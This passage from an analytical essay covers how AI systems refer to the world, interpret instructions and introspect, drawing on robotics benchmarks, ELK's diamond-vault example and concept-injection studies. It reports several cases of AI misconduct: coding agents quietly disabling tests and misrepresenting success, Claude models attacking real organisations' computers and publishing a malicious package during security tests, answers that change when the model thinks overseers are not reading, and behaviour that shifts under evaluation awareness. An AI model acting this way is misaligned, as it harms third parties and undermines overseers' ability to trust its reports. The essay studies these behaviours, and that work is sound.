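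Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, express the problem with Bayes' rule:

P(movement | image, instruction) ∝ P(movement | image) × P(instruction | movement, image).

The first factor on the right represents what is usually appropriate in the scene. It can outweigh the instruction, much as the prior outweighed the evidence about the statue in the fog.

They first removed the instructions from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. The success rate of π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, fell from 96.9% to 51.7%, so it still succeeded about half the time without being told the task. The rate fell from 98.0% to 10.2% in the part of LIBERO where the scene stays the same and the goals differ.

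Fang and colleagues then wrote 50 tasks that kept LIBERO's scenes but gave new instructions the robot could carry out. π0.5 touched the object in the instruction 30.8% of the time and the object from its training task 65.6% of the time. It completed the new task in 13.2% of attempts and the training task in 60.9%. Another model, OpenVLA-OFT, touched the object in the instruction only 4.7% of the time.

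Poor movement skills can't explain all of this. On one group of tasks, the researchers took away the object that the robot usually picked up, and π0.5's rate of touching the right one rose from 39.3% to 68.5%. They also found a way to strengthen the effect of the instruction without further training. They computed the movement with the instruction and without it, and exaggerated the difference:

a = a(without) + ω[a(with) − a(without)], where ω sets the strength.

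This raised π0.5's rate of touching the right object across all 50 tasks from 30.8% to 40.5%. The model evidently had some information about which object to pick up but was not using it, much like the vision-language models that encoded squiggles they could not match.

Other tests used instructions that made no sense or that the robot could not follow. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a model that made nearly the same movement when given "xxx" instead of the instruction to pick up salad dressing. When the dressing was missing, the robot grasped at the air where the dressing usually stood.

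Wulff and Cangelosi examined the internal states of π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, using 10,000 moments from LIBERO recordings. They altered each instruction, then restored the original internal states one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the error in the predicted movement. Rewording the instruction had comparatively little effect, as it should, but naming an object that was not in the scene also had comparatively little effect. Reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", or deleting the instruction had a strong effect, so the models do not ignore language altogether. But the researchers compared every prediction with the original recording, so their results show where words affect the movement, not whether the models interpret them correctly.

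Newer models seem to do better, though the evidence comes mainly from their developers. On its web page for *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, Google DeepMind reports a progress score of 0.76 out of 1 for handling varied instructions, but that category covers paraphrases, typing errors and other languages, not instructions that go against habit. Ai and colleagues tested such instructions directly. Robots in their recordings always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and the researchers asked π0.7 to do the reverse. It did much better than π0.5 and its successor, π0.6.

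They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although all their recordings of that task showed food going from the fridge to the microwave. The generated pictures of the goal were critical for success. Ai and colleagues credit the image generator's earlier training on images from the web. So at least part of the link between the words and the right outcome came from pictures and captions rather than from a robot's experience of moving food.

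### Reference or correction

Much of what action reveals is also available to an observer. Sminchisescu (2026) points out in *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception* that video already contains the consequences of actions. A model can learn from video that cups fall when people let go of them. A system that acts can also choose its evidence, for example by turning a cup around to look for a handle, and its failures can expose mistakes. These advantages help the system find out about the cup, but they do not by themselves make its internal states represent the cup.

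Action can still contribute to reference through training. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training can select states because they produce successful actions. This suggestion fits a model that learns from its own attempts better than one that copies recordings, since a copying model is rewarded for matching the recorded movement whether or not that movement would have worked.

Learning from real attempts helps with two difficulties about what training selects for. The first is that when people judge a model's answers, training may favour whatever they believe. A gripper that closes on air has failed even if people think it succeeded. People may still decide which attempts count as successes, but they can usually see whether the robot is holding the cup. The second difficulty, raised by the wolf classifier, is whether a state is about a thing or only a pattern of pixels. A picture of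 a cup would not help a robot that has to lift a real one, so responding to the pixels is useful here only as a means of responding to the cup, as Neander's theory requires.

Action therefore does more than provide evidence, since it can make what a state is about more definite. But not all reference requires action, if a text-only model can inherit the reference of its words from people. Action may also make a state's object more definite without doing the same for words. A robot can have a state that is clearly about the soup, because that state guides successful grasps of it, and still reach for the soup when someone asks for the salad dressing. Training would connect the word to the object only if it paired the same scene with different instructions and counted picking up the wrong object as a failure.

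## Whether a system takes its instructions to be about the world

A robot can represent both the soup and the salad dressing well and still misapply the words for them. A system interprets instructions reliably if it applies the words to what the speaker meant, does so even in cases unlike those in its training, and can detect when it has misapplied them. The last condition matters because no training covers every case, so some mistakes are bound to happen, and a system that cannot detect them will keep acting on them.

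Suppose someone tells a household robot to throw out the spoiled food in the fridge. The robot might empty the neighbours' fridge, which would be a mistake about the referent (what the words refer to). It might open the right fridge but throw out the blue cheese, which would be a mistake about the boundary between spoiled and edible food. Or it might recognise the spoiled food but hide it at the back of the shelf. The first two are failures of representation, because the robot misrepresents what the instruction covers. In the third case, the robot interprets the instruction correctly but fails to act on it.

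Software agents sometimes fail to treat their instructions as being about the world. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote code for people. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success each appeared in around 2% of the sessions. Some agents reasoned that they should not disable tests and then quietly disabled them, which a better grasp of the word "test" would not have prevented. From the outside, though, it is often hard to tell whether a system has misunderstood an instruction or ignored it.

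### Where a word stops applying

In 1979, Burge gave the best-known example of a mistaken boundary. A man who has had arthritis for years, and has many true beliefs about it, tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. Burge concludes that the man's belief was about arthritis all along, and was false. If the man had grown up with the same bodily history in a community that also used "arthritis" for this kind of thigh pain, the same words would have expressed a true belief about a different ailment.

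Putnam knew that he could not tell elms from beeches. Burge's patient, by contrast, has a definite but mistaken idea of where a word applies, yet Burge holds that he still shares the concept with his doctor.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that machines could share human concepts in much the same way. His main example is a future medical chatbot, and his argument has three steps.

1. The chatbot's job is to diagnose people, and it does this well only if its states are accurate about things like rashes. So those states can represent rashes, and not just the word "rash".
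2. The chatbot can recombine what it represents. If it can represent that someone's skin is red and that a plant is green, it can also represent that someone's skin is green. Many philosophers require this of anything that has concepts.
3. The chatbot defers to human usage, so its concepts have the same content as the human ones.

Butlin illustrates deference with the word "tattoo". Suppose a chatbot has the information that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin, and it calls a mark from a felt-tip pen a tattoo. The user corrects it, and it uses the word differently from then on. Butlin thinks a system disposed to accept such corrections can have the concept of a tattoo without having seen one. A chatbot's ignorance would be the reverse of the patient's, because it could have excellent textbook knowledge of headaches without having had one.

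Butlin denied that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had such concepts, because its developers had trained it only to continue texts. GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of questions in a trivia test, but Butlin thought it probably represented which sentences are common, such as "John succeeded Richard I", rather than who succeeded whom. He thought this partly because he expected GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions. In his view, using GPT-3 to diagnose patients would not change this, because content depends on what shaped a system, not on how people later use it.

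Goldstein and Levinstein reject arguments of this kind because a model may come to represent the world in order to predict text. Butlin's distinction also counts in favour of newer models, because later training that rewards accurate answers makes them more like his chatbot than like GPT-3.

A more practical difficulty is deciding whom the chatbot should defer to. If Burge's patient tells the chatbot that his arthritis has reached his thigh, a chatbot that defers to him will wrongly apply the word to a condition outside the joints. Butlin suggests that a checked store of medical knowledge could govern technical terms, while users could correct the chatbot's everyday words. That works for "arthritis" and "tattoo". But instructions often contain words like "spoiled" and "rubbish", and the only expert on what they mean may be the person who gave the instruction.

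That person may also be absent. Suppose the owner of a workshop tells a robot to clear away the rubbish overnight, and the robot finds a heap of wooden offcuts that she is saving for a shelf. If the robot is disposed to accept her corrections, "rubbish" plausibly means the same for the robot as for her, even while she is asleep. Burge's patient was wrong about arthritis before he saw the doctor, and for the same reason the robot would be mistaken if it threw the offcuts away. So deference may be enough for the robot to share her concept when nobody is there to consult, but it does not make the robot's interpretation reliable, because the robot would learn of its mistake only in the morning.

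During the night, the robot needs a way to tell that the offcuts are a doubtful case. It could compare them with things the owner has thrown out before and set aside anything too different. Past usage is a good substitute for the owner in familiar cases, but it helps least in the cases least like the robot's training. Sometimes there is no usage to find, because the owner herself has not decided whether the offcuts are rubbish. The robot can then only leave them where they are.

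### The diamond, its image and what people believe

A system can also do well for a long time while tracking the wrong thing, as the wolf classifier did with pale backgrounds. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but the vault's machinery is too complicated for them to operate.

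1. A predictor receives footage from the camera and a possible sequence of actions.
2. It predicts what the camera will show if the system takes those actions.
3. Another model, trained on people's judgments, estimates how good the predicted footage would look to a person.
4. The system searches for actions that lead to good-looking footage and carries them out.

The owners want the system to keep the diamond safe. But if a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the footage looks just as good as if the system had stopped the thief. Christiano and colleagues argue that if the predictor predicts that a swap will fool the camera, it must in some sense know about the swap, because otherwise it could not have worked out what the camera would show. They ask how to extract this knowledge.

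Christiano and colleagues first propose training a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People would train it on situations they fully understand and hope that it also answers honestly in situations they don't. They describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" puts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

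When a reporter answers that the diamond is there, the state behind the answer could therefore be about the diamond, the image of a diamond in the footage, or what a person would believe. This is the distality problem with an extra stage, since the causal chain now continues past the camera image to somebody's belief. The table gives the answer each kind of state would produce to the question "Is the diamond there?"

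| Situation | State about the diamond | State about the image | State about a person's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, pedestal visibly empty | No | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, photograph of it clumsily taped over the lens | No | Yes | No |
| Diamond stolen, convincing fake in its place | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond in place, camera replaying old footage of an empty pedestal | Yes | No | No |

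Ordinary training cases resemble the first two rows, which fit all three kinds of state. The clumsy photograph would rule out a state that is only about the image, and Christiano and colleagues allow for obvious tampering in the training they describe. Only the last two rows separate the diamond from people's beliefs about it, but people who see only the footage will label those cases wrongly.

If people label every recording correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator both get a perfect score, and the data give no reason to expect one rather than the other. But if people label 1,000 recordings and a fake fools them in three, the direct translator disagrees with three labels and the human simulator with none, so training favours the simulator.

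One remedy is to create cases where somebody knows the truth independently of the footage. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the recording. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of three and exploits one. An observer thinks of three others, finds that nobody has exploited them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

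A reporter could pass even this test by simulating an observer thorough enough to check all hundred weaknesses. It would then catch every trick a human operator could come up with, but it might still fail once the AI system found a trick that no person would understand. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data alone cannot solve the problem in the worst case.

That conclusion is less discouraging than it sounds, because they reject any method for which they can describe one plausible failure, however unlikely. Planted fakes still rule out some wrong reporters, and they help with the worry that training may select states for tracking what the judges believe. If the data include correctly labeled fakes that fool observers, a state that tracks the diamond does better than one that tracks what those observers believe, and training can select it for that reason.

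The example also shows why grounded states are not enough for reliable interpretation. The predictor may have a state that tracks the diamond perfectly, even as a thief carries it out of the vault. If the reporter is a human simulator, the system would still answer a question about the diamond by working out what a human would believe instead of consulting that state.

### Real computers in a simulated exercise

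In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and the task of retrieving a secret from a target machine. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The exercise was about simulated machines, so a model that attacked real ones was applying its instructions to the wrong machines.

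In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In its reasoning, the model correctly described the company as real, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and the network could reach it. A shared name can mislead much as "that cup" can pick out the wrong one of two identical cups. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This suggests that the mistake about what the exercise covered helped cause the attack, although the model also almost never questioned its assumption.

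Another model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was a replica of the entire internet. When it later discovered its mistake, it immediately stopped the attack, as a reliable interpreter should. This may have been luck, since the model continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns.

The case of Claude Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository programmers install software from, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September because it had relied on what the models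 said they believed.

Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received from other computers during the incident, one at a time. These instances judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the signs of a real system, but it made little use of this ability in the middle of a task, much as other models encoded squiggles that they then failed to match.

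Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model now wrote that its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of them, as before. If it had acted only because it believed everything was simulated, it should have acted less often when it doubted this. The model stopped using its original route to upload the package only after Anthropic added a line stating outright that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet. In 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

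Mythos 5 seems to have misrepresented its setting, and to have changed its behaviour little when it did recognise that the setting might be real. Better recognition of real systems would have corrected only part of the problem.

Anthropic then tried to compare the model's statements with what its internal states represented. This is a practical version of the diamond problem, and researchers now have rough versions of the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined. One tool, called a natural language autoencoder, turns an internal state into a paragraph of explanation. Another measures how closely a state resembles those that usually come before a particular word. The results weakly suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal states, or inconsistent with them. But the first tool sometimes produces fabricated explanations, and the second scores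 only single words. Researchers also have no independent record of what the model represented, so they cannot label its states as they could label a planted fake.

Anthropic still puts more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, but those answers have problems too. When the researchers asked whether the model's actions might be doing real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers. This rose to 27% when they presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read, whereas a direct translator's answer would not depend on who was going to read it.

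### Acting without knowing whether the setting is real

No system can tell a real setting from a perfect simulation by its input alone, and neither could a person, as the brain in a vat shows. Mythos 5 was not in that position, because it had plenty of evidence that other instances of the model could read correctly. But even a system that is unsure can take account of what a mistake would cost. Suppose that a successful attack is worth 1 point in a simulation and costs 1,000 points against a real company. If p is the probability that the company is real, attacking is worthwhile only if

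(1 − p) × 1 > p × 1,000,

which requires p to be below about 0.1%.

At one point in Anthropic's reruns, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% probability that its target was real. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it called this estimate a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most. In 56% of cases like this, where the model had first admitted some chance of real harm, it went on to claim that its surroundings were certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7% of them. The researchers' question pointed out what the estimate implied but supplied no new evidence about the target, so it did not justify lowering the estimate.

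In a simulated copy of part of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the result doesn't show what they would do on the real internet.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic's principles for Claude say it is prudent to "behave as if the consequences may be real". A model that followed this advice would not need to know whether it was in a test. But models do seem to take tests into account. cheema discusses figures from Anthropic on how often models' internal states suggested that they were treating the situation as a test in a way that influenced a choice. In an automated audit, this appeared to happen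 in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. These models were right about their situation, but the figures do not show whether they would have behaved better or worse outside a test. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of this.

In an earlier experiment, Anthropic told Claude to assess whether it was in a test or a real deployment before it acted, and Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a difference in the other direction. All six models it studied responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests than in comparable real use.

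When Hsu and Arnesen told an agent that it was in an evaluation, its success rate did not change significantly. When they told it what the evaluation was testing, the rate changed a great deal, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. This is better evidence about causes than Anthropic's comparison, which grouped runs by what Claude had stated, because whatever led Claude to call a situation real might also have led it to misbehave. The models that most often stated a wrong objective tended to have the largest gaps between tests and real use, so at least some of their failures in tests may come from misunderstanding what the task is about.

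## Whether a system can interpret its own outputs

Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of the attacks on real computers because that explanation relied on what its models said they believed. A system's statements about itself raise a different problem from its statements about the world. Suppose a household robot reports, "The milk has gone off. I checked the date." The first sentence is about the world, and the robot understands it only if it has states that track milk and spoilage and guide its use of those words. The second is about the robot itself, and we can rely on it only if checking the date caused the robot to say so. The robot might instead have added it because people often write such things after a claim like the first.

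### Fabrication and hallucination

A language model produces true and fabricated statements by the same process of picking likely tokens. This resembles the Common Kind Claim, which holds that seeing a wall and hallucinating one are fundamentally the same kind of event. The resemblance might suggest that a model has no contact with the facts even when its statements are true.

But the comparison with perceptual hallucination fits text-only models poorly. Seeing a wall differs from hallucinating one because the wall is actually in view. A model doesn't have Canberra in view even when it correctly answers "Canberra", so its true statements are more like memories of something read than like perceptions. Its fabricated statements are more like false memories or confident guesses. Many of them are also about real things, which makes them closer to illusions than to hallucinations. "Peano was born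 in Paris", for example, is a mistake about a real person. An invented court case is a better match for hallucination, because there is no case for the statement to be about.

A person can also hallucinate a wall without being misled, if they know it is not there, whereas a fabricated output is already a claim that something is true.

Two outputs of the same process can still differ in ways that matter. A model uses the same weights to produce true and fabricated statements, but the vectors it computes may differ. Similarly, a quiz contestant uses the same brain to remember and to guess, but can often tell which they are doing.

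The comparison works better for vision-language models, which sometimes describe objects that are not in the picture. Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for the ability to tell what one has perceived from what one has imagined. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in the model Gemma-3-27B by adding a pattern that stands for an absent object to its internal vectors. When they added the pattern to the vectors for the image, 87% of the model's captions for 108 photographs mentioned the absent object, compared with none when they left the pattern out. In one case the model described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra.

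Leaving aside whether the model experiences anything, this is fairly close to a hallucination, because a state that normally goes with seeing a pizza led the model to report one. It also shows that a model can be in the kind of state suggested to explain some answers given without an image. But the researchers inserted the pattern themselves, and they leave open whether ordinary fabrications arise this way. The model was also much less misled when they asked directly whether the object was in the picture. It wrongly said yes for 12 to 19% of the photographs, compared with 7% without an inserted pattern, and unrelated patterns had a similar effect.

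### Internal signals of truth

If a model represents true and fabricated statements differently, a probe might be able to tell them apart. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) traces this idea to work from 2022 and 2023, which found that models could assess the validity of their own claims and that simple probes could separate true from false statements.

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained linear probes on three small open models, using four sets of test material. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The best probes scored between 0.904 and 1.000, while methods that compare several answers from the same model scored at most 0.541.

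The probes were tested on new examples from the same sets they were trained on. If the false statements in a set share some other feature, such as their style, a probe can learn that feature, as the wolf classifier learned to detect snow. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) used trivia, mathematics and medical questions in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*. Their probes worked well on new questions of the same kind and could help predict an error before the model wrote its answer, but transfer to very different material remained difficult. So the near-perfect scores are weak evidence for a general signal of truth.

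Even a reliable signal of fabrication might not be a form of self-knowledge. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that probes can detect fabricated output using the internal states of a model other than the one that wrote it. An editor can similarly spot a doubtful claim without knowing what the writer was thinking. Such a signal is evidence about whether a model grasps what a statement says about the world, but not about whether it can access how it came to make the statement. The study also used the same annotation convention for training and testing, so its probes may track what the annotators counted as unsupported.

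A probe's success also does not show that the model uses the signal. *Geometry of Divergence* cites some evidence that models do, from work in which shifting a model's states in a direction associated with truth made its answers more factual. This result also suggests that models do not fully use the information they have.

### Inner sense and its rivals

The inner-sense theory, which Armstrong and Lycan defended, offers one account of how a system could know about its own states. It holds that people know their own minds by something like perception. A mechanism scans other mental states and produces further states about them, much as vision produces states about external objects.

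Sydney Shoemaker objected in the 1990s that if self-knowledge depended on an inner sense, it would be too easy to lose. People can be blind to colours and still be rational, so a rational person could also be "self-blind": they would have beliefs and understand what beliefs are, but could learn about their own only by watching what they did. Shoemaker argued that no such person is possible. A rational person who believes that it is raining can see how odd it would be to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it", and so will say "I believe it is raining" when asked. They would behave just like someone with ordinary self-knowledge, and Shoemaker saw no reason to deny that they had it.

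A rival view explains why people can so easily tell what they believe. Evans observed that when someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the state of the world, not your mind. Alex Byrne developed this into a general account in which people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. Peter Carruthers thinks people interpret themselves by the same kind of inference they use on others.

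A language model could follow Evans's procedure. When asked whether it believes that Canberra is Australia's capital, it could use the same state it uses to name the capital, without looking inward. However, a robot cannot find out by considering the world whether it checked the date or only guessed, because that depends on what happened inside it.

Shoemaker's argument does not settle whether models have an inner sense. It applies to rational beings, but a model might say that it is raining and then deny having any beliefs because its developers trained it to. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model can detect its own states.

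### Planting a concept

The best-known experiment is in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first released in 2025.

1. Record a model's internal vector when someone asks it to talk about a word, such as "bread".
2. Subtract the average vector for other words. The remainder, v, stands for what is distinctive about bread.
3. Tell the model that researchers may inject "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it detects one.
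4. While it processes the question and answers, replace its internal vector h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the response was coherent, reported detecting a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The required order excludes cases where the model infers that something is wrong from having already written about bread, for example. With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injections also did not make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

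In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if Opus 4.1 had written it, then asked the model whether it had meant to. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's states before the word appeared, it tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier states as well as the text. A system needs this to distinguish what it meant to say from words that merely appear in the conversation.

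Lindsey requires introspection to be accurate, to depend on the state it describes, and to depend on it by an internal route. His fourth condition, for which he has only indirect evidence, is that the model must represent its own state as such and not just put it into words. He also warns that a model may embellish a correct report, for example by describing an injected thought as "overly intense".

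### Noticing that something is wrong

Other researchers have repeated the experiment on open models, with mixed results. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B detected an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%, with no false alarms. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%. When Qwen named a wrong one, it chose "apple" in 74.8% of cases, whatever the researchers had injected.

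The models therefore seem to detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Some of this apparent detection may not be genuine. At one setting, injections led Qwen to agree 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the detection is real.

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* reports no successes in 400 trials under Lindsey's stricter standard. That test used only two concepts and a compressed version of the model, so it is weaker evidence than Lederman and Mahowald's larger study.

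*Introspection or entropy?* tested 14 open models and suggests a simpler explanation than introspection. Injections made the models less certain in general, so their answers shifted towards "yes" even when they were asked whether the Earth is flat. On average, the shift was no greater for the question about injected thoughts. An author of *Latent Introspection* (2026) replied that these tests kept the injection active while the model answered, whereas that paper's tests switched it off first. In that paper's experiments, a Qwen model denied any injection in its written answers, but its internal states showed signs that it had detected one. Its sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt explained how introspection in AI might work, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. However, a similar explanation made a Llama model less accurate.

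Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked what the models were detecting. They added trials with no injection, where the prompt instead told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models could not tell the prompted trials from the injected ones. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing what had caused them. But nobody would call it introspection if a simple rule detected injections by printing "my activations were altered" whenever a number grew too large.

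In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's processing of one of nine sentences and asked the model which one they had altered. The trained model OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. However, a linear probe could find the altered sentence 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network with random weights. A disturbance leaves a trace that later parts of the network can easily pick up, so reporting it need not involve any broader ability to inspect what the network is doing.

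Training affects whether a model reports what it detects. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the version of Gemma-3-27B not trained for chat claimed to detect injections about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, the ability to tell the difference appeared after preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. Early features responded to the injection and suppressed later ones that otherwise produced the answer "no". Weakening Gemma's tendency to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, but false alarms occurred in 7.3% of trials. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found separate attention heads for reporting that something had changed and for reporting where.

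At least some models have a real mechanism for noticing injections, but it is doubtful that its states are about the model's own thoughts. Preference training on any of several kinds of ordinary material was enough to produce the ability, and nothing in that material rewarded the model for noticing injections. On a teleosemantic theory, the mechanism therefore does not have the function of tracking injections, however reliably it responds to them. Training a model specifically to report its states could change this.

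Pictures make the task harder. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also told six vision-language models about injected thoughts and asked them to report separately what they saw and what they detected. Only Gemma-3-27B reliably identified the concepts, doing so in 35% of trials with a plain grey image but only 3% with an object in view. Stronger injections made it more likely to report the concept as something it saw, which it did in 51% of trials at one setting. A model that can name a concept in its states may still be wrong about whether the concept came from the camera, and a robot would need to get this right to report reliably that it saw the milk.

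### Explaining a sum

Concept injection is an artificial test, and people more often ask a model how it reached an answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum at roughly 92, while another computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it had done this, its reply described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

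The model's explanation that it carried the 1 is a good justification, since that method does give 95, but it is a false account of what the model did. The model had learned from people's writing how to explain a sum and had learned separately how to do one, and nothing in its training required the two to match. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether 95 is right, but predicting where the model will make mistakes requires knowing the method it actually uses.

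People also give wrong explanations of their own behavior. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the right, but said they chose it for its quality. Lederman and Mahowald see a parallel with models that detect an injection and then make up its content. The parallel is a reason not to hold models to a standard that people fail, but it is not a reason to trust either kind of explanation.

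### Claiming to look again

Vision-language models often write things like "let me check the figure again" while working on a problem. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models re-examine the image when they write such remarks. They made 800 pairs of similar images that require different answers to the same question, for example because one detail of a diagram has changed. After a model had reasoned about the first image, the researchers swapped in the second, added a remark about checking the image again, and let the model continue.

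All 15 open models did worse than when they saw the second image from the start. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, fell from 88.8% to 34.1%. The version not trained to do this fell only from 81.1% to 61.3%. The thinking model did worse the more of its earlier reasoning the researchers kept, apparently because it continued from its own text rather than from the picture.

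The model did about as badly, at 35.3%, when the researchers swapped the image at points where it had written such a remark itself, so their having supplied the remark doesn't seem to explain the result. A fairer objection is that people also miss changes they have no reason to expect, so missing the swap would not by itself show that a model had not looked.

When a user asked the same model to look again, with the same reasoning still in the conversation, its accuracy returned to 85.4%. The model could evidently use the new image, but its own remark did not lead it to do so. The user's request also increased the model's attention weight on the image by about twice as much as the remark did. Artificially doubling that weight in a smaller thinking model raised its score from 36.6% to 54.8%, so a lack of attention to the image was part of the cause of the failure.

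*Seeing but Not Believing* reports, however, that vision-language models often attend to the right part of a picture and still answer wrongly. Shi and colleagues could not run their test on closed models, so the leading commercial systems may do better. Until someone tests those systems, it is reasonable to ask a robot to recheck what it says it has seen, such as the date on a carton of milk.
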